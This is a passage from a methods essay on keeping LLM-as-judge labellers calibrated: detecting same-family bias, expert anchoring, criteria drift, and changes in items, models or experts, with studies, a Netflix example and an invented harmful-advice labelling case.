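where $b_c$ is how strong the candidate is in general and $\gamma_{jc}$ is any extra support from that particular judge. The obvious test compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three. This gives $\tfrac43(b_f+\gamma_{ff})$ for family $f$, which mixes strength with bias. Comparing the four judges' support for the same family gives $\tfrac43\gamma_{ff}$, and the strength drops out.

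The choice of test greatly affects the estimated bias. The first test put Qwen's bias at 16 percentage points and Yi's at about zero. The second put both at 7.6 points, with a range of 3.4 to 8.4 across the four families. Adding blind human judgements didn't reduce the effect. Text from a judge's own family was also about twice as predictable to it, per token, and controlling for this removed 61% of the effect. This is consistent with judges favouring familiar writing but doesn't prove it.

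*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no same-family bias. It took judges' scores for answers from three models, subtracted the human scores, and then subtracted whatever the judges from other families had in common. The remainder was at most 0.035 standard deviations for any family, well within chance. Same-family bias seems common but not universal, so a team has to measure it for its own labeller.

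If the experts label independently, this bias shows up as ordinary disagreement between them and the labeller, which misses harm in one chatbot's replies more often than in another's. The team can detect it by measuring error rates separately for each chatbot, as Fiedler recommends for other reasons. If the experts instead check labels that the model has proposed, its leniency can enter the reference labels and so go undetected in the comparison. *Judging the Judges (2025)* reports a similar problem at TREC 2024, a competition for search systems, where an entry connected with the automatic labelling process scored consistently better on the automatic labels than on manual ones.

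### Learning what one meant

Experts also change their minds for good reasons. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners use a tool that helps people build automatic checks for model outputs. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to change those criteria, and some went back and altered earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and argue that people can't fully define their criteria before seeing the outputs.

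In the invented case, an expert might accept an early reply that approves of stopping antidepressants because the user sounds well informed. Twenty replies later, after reading one about insulin, the expert realises that the user's confidence is irrelevant and that the earlier reply should have mentioned a doctor. The first label was wrong by the expert's own standard, which the expert hadn't yet put into words, and forbidding any revision would preserve the mistake.

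This kind of learning is hard to distinguish from anchoring, because an expert who has absorbed the model's habits may sincerely report having learned. Asking the expert is therefore not enough, but several other kinds of evidence can help.

If the experts reread agreements as well as disagreements, the direction of their changes can help show whether they have revised their criterion or anchored on the model's labels. An expert who now insists on a mention of a doctor will change some labels towards the model's and others away from them. If almost every change is towards the model's label, anchoring is the more likely explanation. This test doesn't work on the 26 disagreements alone, because with only two labels any change must be towards the model's.

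The team can get stronger evidence from a small experiment that shows the model's label on 13 of the disputed replies, chosen at random, and hides it on the other 13. If the experts learned from rereading, they should change about as many labels in each half. If they change seven where they can see the model's label and two where they can't, seeing the label probably caused the difference. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in that direction about one time in 20, so the team would want to repeat the test on more replies.

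The team could also compare the revised labels with those of a model from another family, whose labels the experts haven't seen. If the revised labels move towards the first model's alone, they probably reflect that model's peculiarities. A move towards both is ambiguous, because models resemble one another. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, Llama's labels matched GPT-4's better (an F1 of 0.62) than either model's matched those of the unaided humans (0.44 and 0.47).

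### Prompting in the dark

One response to criteria drift is to skip the expert labels and let people refine the prompt until the output looks right. *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) tested this with 20 participants, mostly graduate students who used language models regularly. Each participant wrote a prompt for GPT-4o to rate the sentiment of tweets about Covid-19 on a five-point scale. They then read the model's labels and revised the prompt at least four times, with no labelled items to measure progress against. At the end, each participant labelled 50 tweets by hand, and the researchers scored every version of that participant's prompt against those labels.

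After four revisions, accuracy had improved for 9 of the 20 participants, fallen for 10 and stayed the same for one. Average accuracy rose from 54.2% to 55.3%. The participants still rated their satisfaction with the system's performance at 6.35 out of 7, so satisfaction was a poor guide to whether accuracy had improved.

Reading more output seemed to help. Six of the ten people who had 50 tweets to review in each round improved by the end of the session, compared with three of the ten who had ten tweets. Seeing the model's explanations seemed to hurt: two of the eight people who saw them improved, compared with seven of the twelve who didn't. Both comparisons are uncertain because the groups are very small and two participants had chosen to do without the explanations.

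The final labels of people who saw the explanations were also more similar to one another. Their average pairwise kappa was 0.33, compared with 0.19 for people who did not see them. He and colleagues suggest that the model was drawing users towards its own behaviour when they were supposed to be adapting it to theirs.

Another of their results may reflect the same effect. Participants who saw explanations scored 59% with their first prompts, against 51% for the others. The researchers attribute this gap to chance, because participants wrote those prompts before seeing any explanation. But participants made the labels used for scoring at the end of the session, after the explanations could have influenced them. If the explanations had pulled those labels towards the model's, even the first prompts would have scored higher. With so few participants, the gap could also reasonably be due to chance.

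He and colleagues recommend labelling at least 50 to 100 items by hand before starting. They also suggest hiding these labels while the user works and showing only a score, so that early opinions don't become fixed. A team with a finished codebook needs this less, but early blind labels also give it a record of what the experts thought before the model influenced them.

### Keeping the reference independent

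Blind relabelling deals with the most direct form of anchoring. In the invented case, the team would mix the 26 disagreements with 40 randomly chosen agreements, shuffle them, and remove both the old expert labels and the model's. The experts would then label all 66 again. The agreements are included because experts who saw only disputed replies would know that something was wrong with every label.

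The 40 agreements also show how often the experts change their minds for no particular reason. If they reverse 15% of their labels in each group, disagreement with the model doesn't predict which labels they will reverse. Gao and colleagues used a similar mixture, with about two disagreements for each agreement. Their main annotators worked without seeing the model's output, and a senior expert who later reviewed disputed cases kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

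Rereading 40 agreements is enough to reveal a serious problem but not to measure it. If two of the 40 are wrong, the full 174 could contain anywhere from about 2 to 29 errors. Once the four slips are corrected as well, true agreement could be anywhere from roughly 75% to 88%. Even if all 40 labels held up, there could still be about 11 errors among the rest. A team that needs a precise figure has to reread most of the agreements, which may take more time than reviewing the original disagreements did.

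If experts must see the model's labels, the team can at least test how carefully they check them. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests adding deliberate errors to the labels that people review and counting how many they catch. If the experts approve six of ten planted errors, their approval of the other labels is weak evidence that those labels are correct. The team has to remove the planted errors afterwards. It should also tell the experts beforehand that some labels will be wrong, though this warning may make them more careful than usual.

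The final test raises a different difficulty. The experts labelled the 200 held-out replies at the start, so the model couldn't have influenced those labels. But if the experts have since clarified the codebook, the labels may follow an older standard. Asking the same people to update them would bring back whatever they had absorbed from weeks of reading the model's answers. (Experts' standards can also shift over months for reasons unrelated to the model.)

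Fresh experts avoid this dependence on the model. They receive the current codebook and label the held-out replies independently, without seeing the model's labels or reasons. Suppose the model matches the original experts' updated labels on 92% of the replies but the fresh experts' labels on only 84%. The original experts may have moved towards the model, or they may share an understanding that the codebook doesn't make clear. The team can ask both groups for their reasons on the replies where they differ, still without showing them the model's. If the original experts can point to a rule they forgot to write down, the codebook needs that rule. If their reasons repeat the model's wording, anchoring is the better explanation.

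New experts can't detect a bias that is already in the codebook they are given. If a model drafted the rule that only sudden withdrawal of medication is harmful, the new experts will apply that rule and agree with the labeller. The team can check for this by giving some of them the original codebook, written before the model was involved, and comparing their labels with those of the other new experts on the same replies.

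## How agreement decays after calibration

In the invented case, the final prompt matched the experts on 90% of the held-out replies. Suppose the team keeps using the labeller on each month's new replies. Six months later, the experts label 200 of the latest replies, and the model matches them on only 82%, although the prompt has not changed.

This drop in agreement has three possible causes. Users may be asking the chatbot about different things, the company that hosts the labelling model may have changed it, or the experts may now apply the codebook differently. Any of these could lower agreement on new replies by the same amount, so the 82% isn't enough to identify the cause.

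To find the cause of a drop in agreement, the team needs an anchor set, a fixed group of items with fixed human labels that the model relabels at intervals. The 200 held-out replies can serve as anchors after the final test, provided nobody then uses them to revise the prompt. Each cause produces a different pattern of results on the anchors.

| What changed | When the model relabels the anchors | When the experts relabel the anchors without seeing their old labels |
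|---|---|---|
| The items | Same labels as before | Same labels as before |
| The model | Different labels | Same labels as before |
| The experts | Same labels as before | Different labels |

Some labels will change even when nothing else has. Soon after calibration, the team should have the model and the experts each label some anchors twice to measure this background rate. More than one thing can change at once.

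### When the items change

A prompt tuned to last month's replies may work poorly on this month's. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, tested how well repeated recalibration addresses this problem. They used 600 German and English conversations with shopping chatbots, which people had rated from 1 to 5 for qualities such as bias. In each run, a judge scored 500 conversation turns one at a time, and the average of three human ratings became available after each turn. The judge was either GPT-5.4-nano or a compressed version of Gemma 4.

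An automatic method could revise the prompt after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, using only the turns seen so far. In the drift tests, the mix of ratings changed abruptly after turn 214, so 51 turns with the new mix passed before the next scheduled revision.

Some methods rewrite the prompt's text. In Rubric Synthesis, a stronger model writes twelve candidate rubrics from recent human ratings, and the best-scoring candidate replaces the current rubric if it scores higher. Two other methods keep the text and choose which rated turns to show as worked examples. Choosing up to 16 examples from 32 candidates gives about 2.4 billion possible sets, so both methods search for a good set instead of testing every one.

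Simulated annealing starts from one set and repeatedly adds, removes or replaces a single example. It always accepts a change that lowers the error. It also accepts some changes that raise the error, which lets it escape from a set that no single change would improve. In the usual version, it accepts a rise of $\Delta$ with probability

$$e^{-\Delta/T}$$

where $T$, called the temperature, shrinks after every step. Kleinkop and colleagues started at 1.36 with a cooling rate of 0.66. If each step multiplies the temperature by that rate, a change that raises the error by 0.1 has a 93% chance of acceptance at the start, 56% after five steps and about 1% after ten.

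The Tree-structured Parzen Estimator divides the sets it has already tried into a better group and a worse group, and estimates how common each choice is in each. If the tablets example appears in three-quarters of the better sets and a quarter of the worse ones, the search is more likely to try new sets that include it. Unlike backward elimination, both searches can bring back an example after dropping it.

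Only the Parzen search went on to the drift tests, because Kleinkop and colleagues kept the methods with the best trade-off between error and cost in a preliminary comparison. The table shows the percentage by which four combinations of judge and method reduced the average error compared with the unrevised prompt. Each figure is the median over three Low-First streams.

| Judge and method | Before the shift | Just after the shift | After the next revision | After the last revision |
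|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, rubric rewriting | 58.0 | −12.1 | 10.8 | 24.9 |
| GPT, example selection | 10.5 | 5.1 | 9.3 | 10.9 |
| Gemma, rubric rewriting | 59.2 | −11.0 | 16.0 | 38.6 |
| Gemma, example selection | 39.7 | 39.5 | 33.8 | 32.1 |

With both judges, rewritten rubrics gave the larger gain before the shift but did worse than the original prompt just after it. The examples chosen for Gemma kept nearly all of their advantage. Rewriting a rubric to fit recent turns may have made it too specialised, though Kleinkop and colleagues note that their experiments don't establish this as the cause.

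Part of the fall from 58% to −12% comes from a change in the baseline's error. GPT's average error with the rewritten rubric rose from 0.37 to 0.66 points, but the published percentages imply that its error with the original prompt fell from about 0.9 to 0.6 over the same turns. The original prompt had not changed; the later turns happened to suit it better.

The steadiness of the examples on Gemma was also partly a matter of which stream the judge received. On the other two types of stream, their advantage fell from 43% to 24% and from 40% to 25% after the shift. That is still much better than the rewritten rubric on GPT, which fell from 55% to −78% on one of those types. (On the other type, its advantage grew from 1% to 27%.)

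Selecting examples helped GPT little at any stage. But the search was smaller for GPT, with nine trials and up to 13 candidate examples, compared with 32 trials and up to 32 candidates for Gemma. GPT may benefit less from examples, or the search may have been too small to find good ones.

By the end of the streams, all twelve combinations of judge and method that reached the drift tests were again doing better than the original prompt, but most by a smaller margin than before the shift.

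### When to recalibrate

On the streams where the advantage of GPT's rewritten rubric fell to −78%, the first revision after the shift lowered it further, to −106%. The choice of data may explain this. By default, each revision drew its material from the turns since the previous revision, but scored the candidate prompts on the batch before those turns. At turn 265, that earlier batch consisted of turns 96 to 163, all from before the shift, so the method picked the prompt that best suited the old mix. After the last revision, when half of the scoring batch came from after the shift, the advantage was back to 36%. A team that recalibrates after a change should include recent items among those it uses to compare prompts.

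Kleinkop and colleagues also tried revising the prompt whenever the recent average error reached a threshold, instead of on a fixed schedule. With GPT and rubric rewriting, the median error over the whole stream was 0.53 on the fixed schedule. It fell to 0.47 when an average error of 0.4 over 20 turns triggered a revision, and rose to 0.56 when the trigger was 0.6 over 50 turns.

The quicker rule did best, but its average error of 0.47 was above its threshold of 0.4, so it must have triggered revisions much of the time. Its advantage may come as much from frequent revision as from good timing. The researchers didn't test example selection with these rules.

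The rules also relied on human ratings arriving immediately after every turn. The team in the invented case has expert labels for a small sample, and these may arrive weeks late. It could reasonably recalibrate only when a sample shows a clear drop in agreement, since each revision risks fitting the prompt to noise.

### When the model changes

Switching to a newer model while keeping the same prompt can raise or lower agreement with human labels. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of several models rate passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query. Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini lowered exact agreement with human labels from 55.8% to 35.6% with one prompt, but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% with another.

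Average agreement can also hide losses on individual items. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite replaced version 3.1, agreement rose, but the newer model got 5.7% of the items wrong that the older one had got right. A calibrated labeller may be especially prone to such losses because its worked examples correct one version's mistakes.

When newer models replaced older ones in essay marking, the changes also had no consistent direction. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models on 977 Brazilian student essays. Every replacement shifted the average mark, with shifts ranging from −133 to +125 points on a 1,000-point scale. Agreement with the human marks rose in two cases and fell in two, and the change was unclear in one.

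Requesting a fixed version of a model helps only while the provider offers it. Sunkavalli lost access to one of twelve models partway through the study. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions? (2026)* reports that ten of the fifteen models it measured in May and June 2026 were gone by 17 August. A team can avoid this problem by using a model whose weights it has downloaded, although that model may not be the best labeller available.

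Some changes are unannounced. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, looked for them from 13 September to 12 October 2026. Twice a day, five chatbot set-ups, accessed through their ordinary consumer interfaces, rated the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents on a scale from −5 to 5.

Two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points per action on average. Runs one day apart differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points, most likely because Vasilyev changed the order of the actions every day. Four of the five set-ups then drifted slowly, with runs 25 days apart differing by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more than runs one day apart.

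Sudden changes mattered more than this gradual drift, and Vasilyev identified three of them.

- Mistral's ratings became milder on 27 September, when the company moved the account to a new version of its interface. Their average distance from zero fell from 3.2 to 2.5 and stayed there.
- Claude Opus 5 became much more neutral on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Depending on the effort setting, it rated 8% or 14% of the actions as having no effect, compared with 0.3% or 2.5% on the other days before the release. It then went back to normal.
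- Claude Sonnet 5 gave a later date for the end of its training data on six days. On those days it wrote longer comments and gave lower ratings to a set of hypothetical reforms, but its ratings of the presidential actions changed little.

A fixed model version called through an API is probably steadier than a consumer chatbot. These ratings also have no correct answers, so the study measured consistency rather than agreement with experts. Even so, the Opus episode is a good reason to check the anchors again on another day before recalibrating, because a prompt tuned to the model during those five days would have been fitted to behaviour that soon disappeared.

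### A test that allows constant checking

Relabelling anchors needs no new human labels, so a team can do it continually. But an ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, so someone who runs it after every new label will eventually get one.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) repeated a standard test over a window of recent labels after every anchor label. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, and on 67% of such streams in a second dataset.

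Li's alternative works like a series of bets. Suppose the labeller disagreed with the experts on 10% of the anchors at calibration. The team starts with an imaginary £1 and draws anchors at random for the model to relabel. Each mismatch multiplies the money by 1.9, and each match multiplies it by 0.9. If the mismatch rate is still 10%, the game is fair, because the average multiplier is

$$0.1\times 1.9+0.9\times 0.9=1$$

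If a player starts a fair game with £1 and can't go below zero, the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20. If the chance were higher, the player could stop at £20 and come away with more than £1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The team can therefore check the balance after every label and raise an alarm at £20, with at most a 5% risk of ever raising a false alarm.

If the model has changed and now mislabels more anchors, the money tends to grow. With these multipliers, the money would typically reach £20 after about 70 labels if the mismatch rate had doubled to 20%, and after about 25 if it had risen to 30%.

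Li bets on the gap between the model's scores and the human ones, and sets the size of each bet from earlier results. The test covers five qualities, such as correctness and coherence, and places two bets on each, one for a shift in each direction. To keep the total risk of a false alarm at 10% across all ten bets, it raises an alarm only when one of them has grown a hundredfold. In practice, false alarms occurred on 3% of unchanged streams.

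To check whether the test would detect a real change, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through a stream. Average scores moved by at most 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. With 200 anchors and one relabelled for every five ordinary items, the test raised an alarm in all 60 runs, although two of the alarms seem to have come before the change. The median delay was 498 items, or about 100 anchor labels. With 50 anchors and one relabelled for every 20 items, the test raised an alarm in only four runs.

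The anchors also help explain a change in the labeller's results. If the measured rate of harmful advice rises, either the chatbot has become worse or the labeller has become stricter. The anchors' text is fixed, so a change in the chatbot can't affect their labels. Li's rule is to wait for a set number of items after an alarm about the chatbot, and to attribute the change to the labeller if the anchors also trigger an alarm by then.

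Li tested the rule by giving the judge a stricter prompt. The rule wrongly attributed the change to the chatbot in 29 of 120 runs after a wait of 50 items, and in 10 after a wait of 300. In half of the runs the chatbot had also become worse, but the rule reports only the change in the judge, so the team would have to fix the judge before it could find out about the chatbot's decline.

When the team knows the date of a change, it is simpler to have both versions label the same anchors and compare the results. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, while the smallest change needed about 100. Labels with only two categories carry less information than marks out of 1,000. If a new version changed 5% of the labels, a set of 20 anchors would show no changes about 36% of the time, so the team in the invented case should use all 200.

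### Repairing the prompt for a new model

Part of the lost agreement is easy to restore when the labeller gives numerical scores. Sunkavalli compared each model's marks with human marks on 100 essays and subtracted the average difference. On average, this almost exactly removed a false drop of 133 points between two versions of Claude Sonnet. It helped less with individual essays, where the typical error across the models fell only from 191 points to 160. A labeller that answers "harmful" or "not harmful" gives no scores to adjust this way, so the team has to revise the prompt.

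The evidence on prompts is limited. *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment (2026)* tested two AI tools that classified mathematics tasks. One tool's accuracy had fallen from 75% to 50% over time, and adding examples to the prompt restored it to 75%. The other tool's accuracy had not fallen, and examples raised it from 58% to 67%. The test included only twelve tasks, so the first tool classified three more tasks correctly and the second classified one more.

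*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life (2026)* describes moving a prompt written for Claude 3 Haiku to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Neither manual nor automatic rewriting produced a prompt clearly better than the original, so it makes sense to test the old prompt on the new model before writing a replacement.

### When the experts change

Experts' criteria can shift while they grade, and their standards can also change over weeks. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) studied this with 63 researchers at Duke University. Each rated six AI-generated research ideas and one human-written idea. In a second round, typically about three weeks later, they again rated six AI-generated ideas and the same human-written idea. They had not been told that an idea would be repeated.

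Researchers rated the repeated idea 0.44 points higher the second time on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that individual researchers were inconsistent. The correlation between a person's two ratings of the same idea was only 0.59, using a measure that also counts an overall rise or fall in ratings as disagreement.

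Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues calibrated a language model to the first set of ratings and used it to choose the ideas for the second. The new AI-generated ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but this doesn't show that calibration worked, because the idea repeated unchanged in both rounds rose by more. When the researchers subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea, the new ideas scored 0.16 points lower than the old ones.

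Calibration may still have helped. The interval for the corrected figure runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which leaves room for a gain as large as the original one. The correction is imprecise because it rests on one repeated idea per person. On average, nearly three of the six AI-generated ideas were also the same in both rounds, which would have hidden some of any improvement. Without the repeated idea, though, the researchers would probably have reported a gain they couldn't support.

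The relative weight people gave to qualities such as originality and clarity didn't change detectably between rounds. If the same is true of experts who label harmful advice, they may become stricter or more lenient overall while still caring about the same things. The team could then leave most of the codebook alone and focus on the borderline cases.

Long labelling projects may also change experts more than non-experts. For *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, a study of manipulation in conversations, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 annotators label 30 texts each before and after about two weeks of other labelling. The experts listed an average of 2.3 possible consequences per text the first time and 3.3 the second, while the non-experts' average stayed at about 2.5. Agreement among all the annotators on which manipulation techniques a text contained hardly changed, with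 Krippendorff's alpha going from 0.32 to 0.33.

The timing of labels may matter even within one project. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora (2026)* found a kappa of 0.98 for tweets that all the annotators labelled within a minute of one another, and a kappa 33 points lower when more than a day separated the labels. Shifting standards can't explain all of the difference, because the long gaps were mostly in later batches, when the annotators were under academic pressure, and people who label the same tweet within a minute may be working side by side. It would still be wise to have all three experts label each monthly sample in the same few days.

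### A weekly routine

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix monitors a labeller in use. Netflix's system writes short explanations of why a viewer might like a title, and a language model checks each one against three essential criteria. The system produces hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, too many for people to read.

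Each week, at least three people label a sample of about 300 explanations, and the majority label becomes the reference. The sample contains fixed proportions of explanations that the model passed without revision, passed after revision or rejected. It also favours newly added titles, where problems are most likely to appear first.

The team scores the model and each human rater against the majority label. It raises an alert if the model's score $M(J)$ falls below a limit that depends on the human scores $M(H)$:

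$$M(J)\ \ge\ \operatorname{mean}(M(H))-2\,\operatorname{sd}(M(H))$$

Here "sd" is the standard deviation. If three raters score 95%, 90% and 85%, the mean is 90% and the sd is 5 points, so the model must reach 80%. If the human scores spread out in a difficult week, the limit drops, which keeps the model from failing on items that people also found hard.

But the limit can become very lenient. If the raters score 97%, 91% and 76%, it drops to about 66%, and a single careless rater could cause that. A standard deviation from three people is also a rough estimate. A team with so few raters could add a fixed minimum and investigate any score below it, however widely the raters' scores vary.

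After an alert, the team would tune the rubric again on a dataset that includes the new labels. Someone would review the new rubric before use, and the old one would remain available in case the new one did worse. Netflix hasn't yet needed this procedure, because the model stayed within the limit in every sample over a five-week trial, including on new titles. Five weeks is a short time for drift to appear, and a lenient limit would also miss a moderate decline.

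Even when there was no alert, reviewers reading the samples found explanations that met every criterion but were still confusing, and comparisons between stand-up specials that shared a genre but came from very different cultures. When such a pattern recurred, the company's writing experts revised the guidelines, and the team then tuned the model to match them.

The routine detects a fall in agreement but not its cause, because people label only new explanations each week. If all the raters became more lenient, agreement would fall just as it would if the model had changed. Including 30 anchors in each weekly sample, without marking them as old, and having the model relabel them too would help to distinguish these cases.

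### Finding the cause and choosing the repair

In the invented case, agreement dropped from 90% to 82%. The standard error of the difference between the two samples is about 3.4 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. The team first checks whether the share of harmful replies has changed, since that alone can alter agreement.

The model then relabels the 200 anchors and changes four labels. Two runs soon after calibration had differed on three. The experts relabel 60 anchors blind and reverse about as many labels as they did when the team first measured their consistency. Neither the model nor the experts seem to have changed much. The team reads the 36 disagreements in the new sample and finds that 15 concern weight-loss injections, which nobody had asked about when the experts labelled the calibration set.

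New topics like this call for more examples. The team can turn some of the 15 cases into worked examples and use the others to test whether those examples help the labeller with cases it hasn't been shown. It should also rerun the old calibration items to check whether any labels that were correct are now wrong. The team can then prune the larger example set, using old and new items together. Pruning on the new items alone could remove examples that the older topics still need.

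If the anchors had shown that the model changed, the team would start by removing examples, because the examples corrected the old model's mistakes. The team can run the new model on the calibration set with the codebook alone, and then with the six old examples. If the examples no longer help, discarding them and repeating the calibration from the beginning is better than adding more corrections. The team can keep using the old version in the meantime if it is still available.

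If the experts start labelling differently, the team needs to decide whether to change the standard before anyone edits the prompt. If the experts have good reasons for their new labels, such as new medical guidance, the team should update the codebook and have them relabel the calibration set, the anchors and the worked examples. If the change affects many labels, the team should start over. If the experts can't give a reason, they can review the codebook and some of the original cases together, and the prompt can stay as it is.

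After any of these repairs, the team needs freshly labelled replies to test the new prompt. The harm rates from before and after the repair also come from different labellers, so to compare them, the team can have the repaired labeller relabel a random sample of the older replies.
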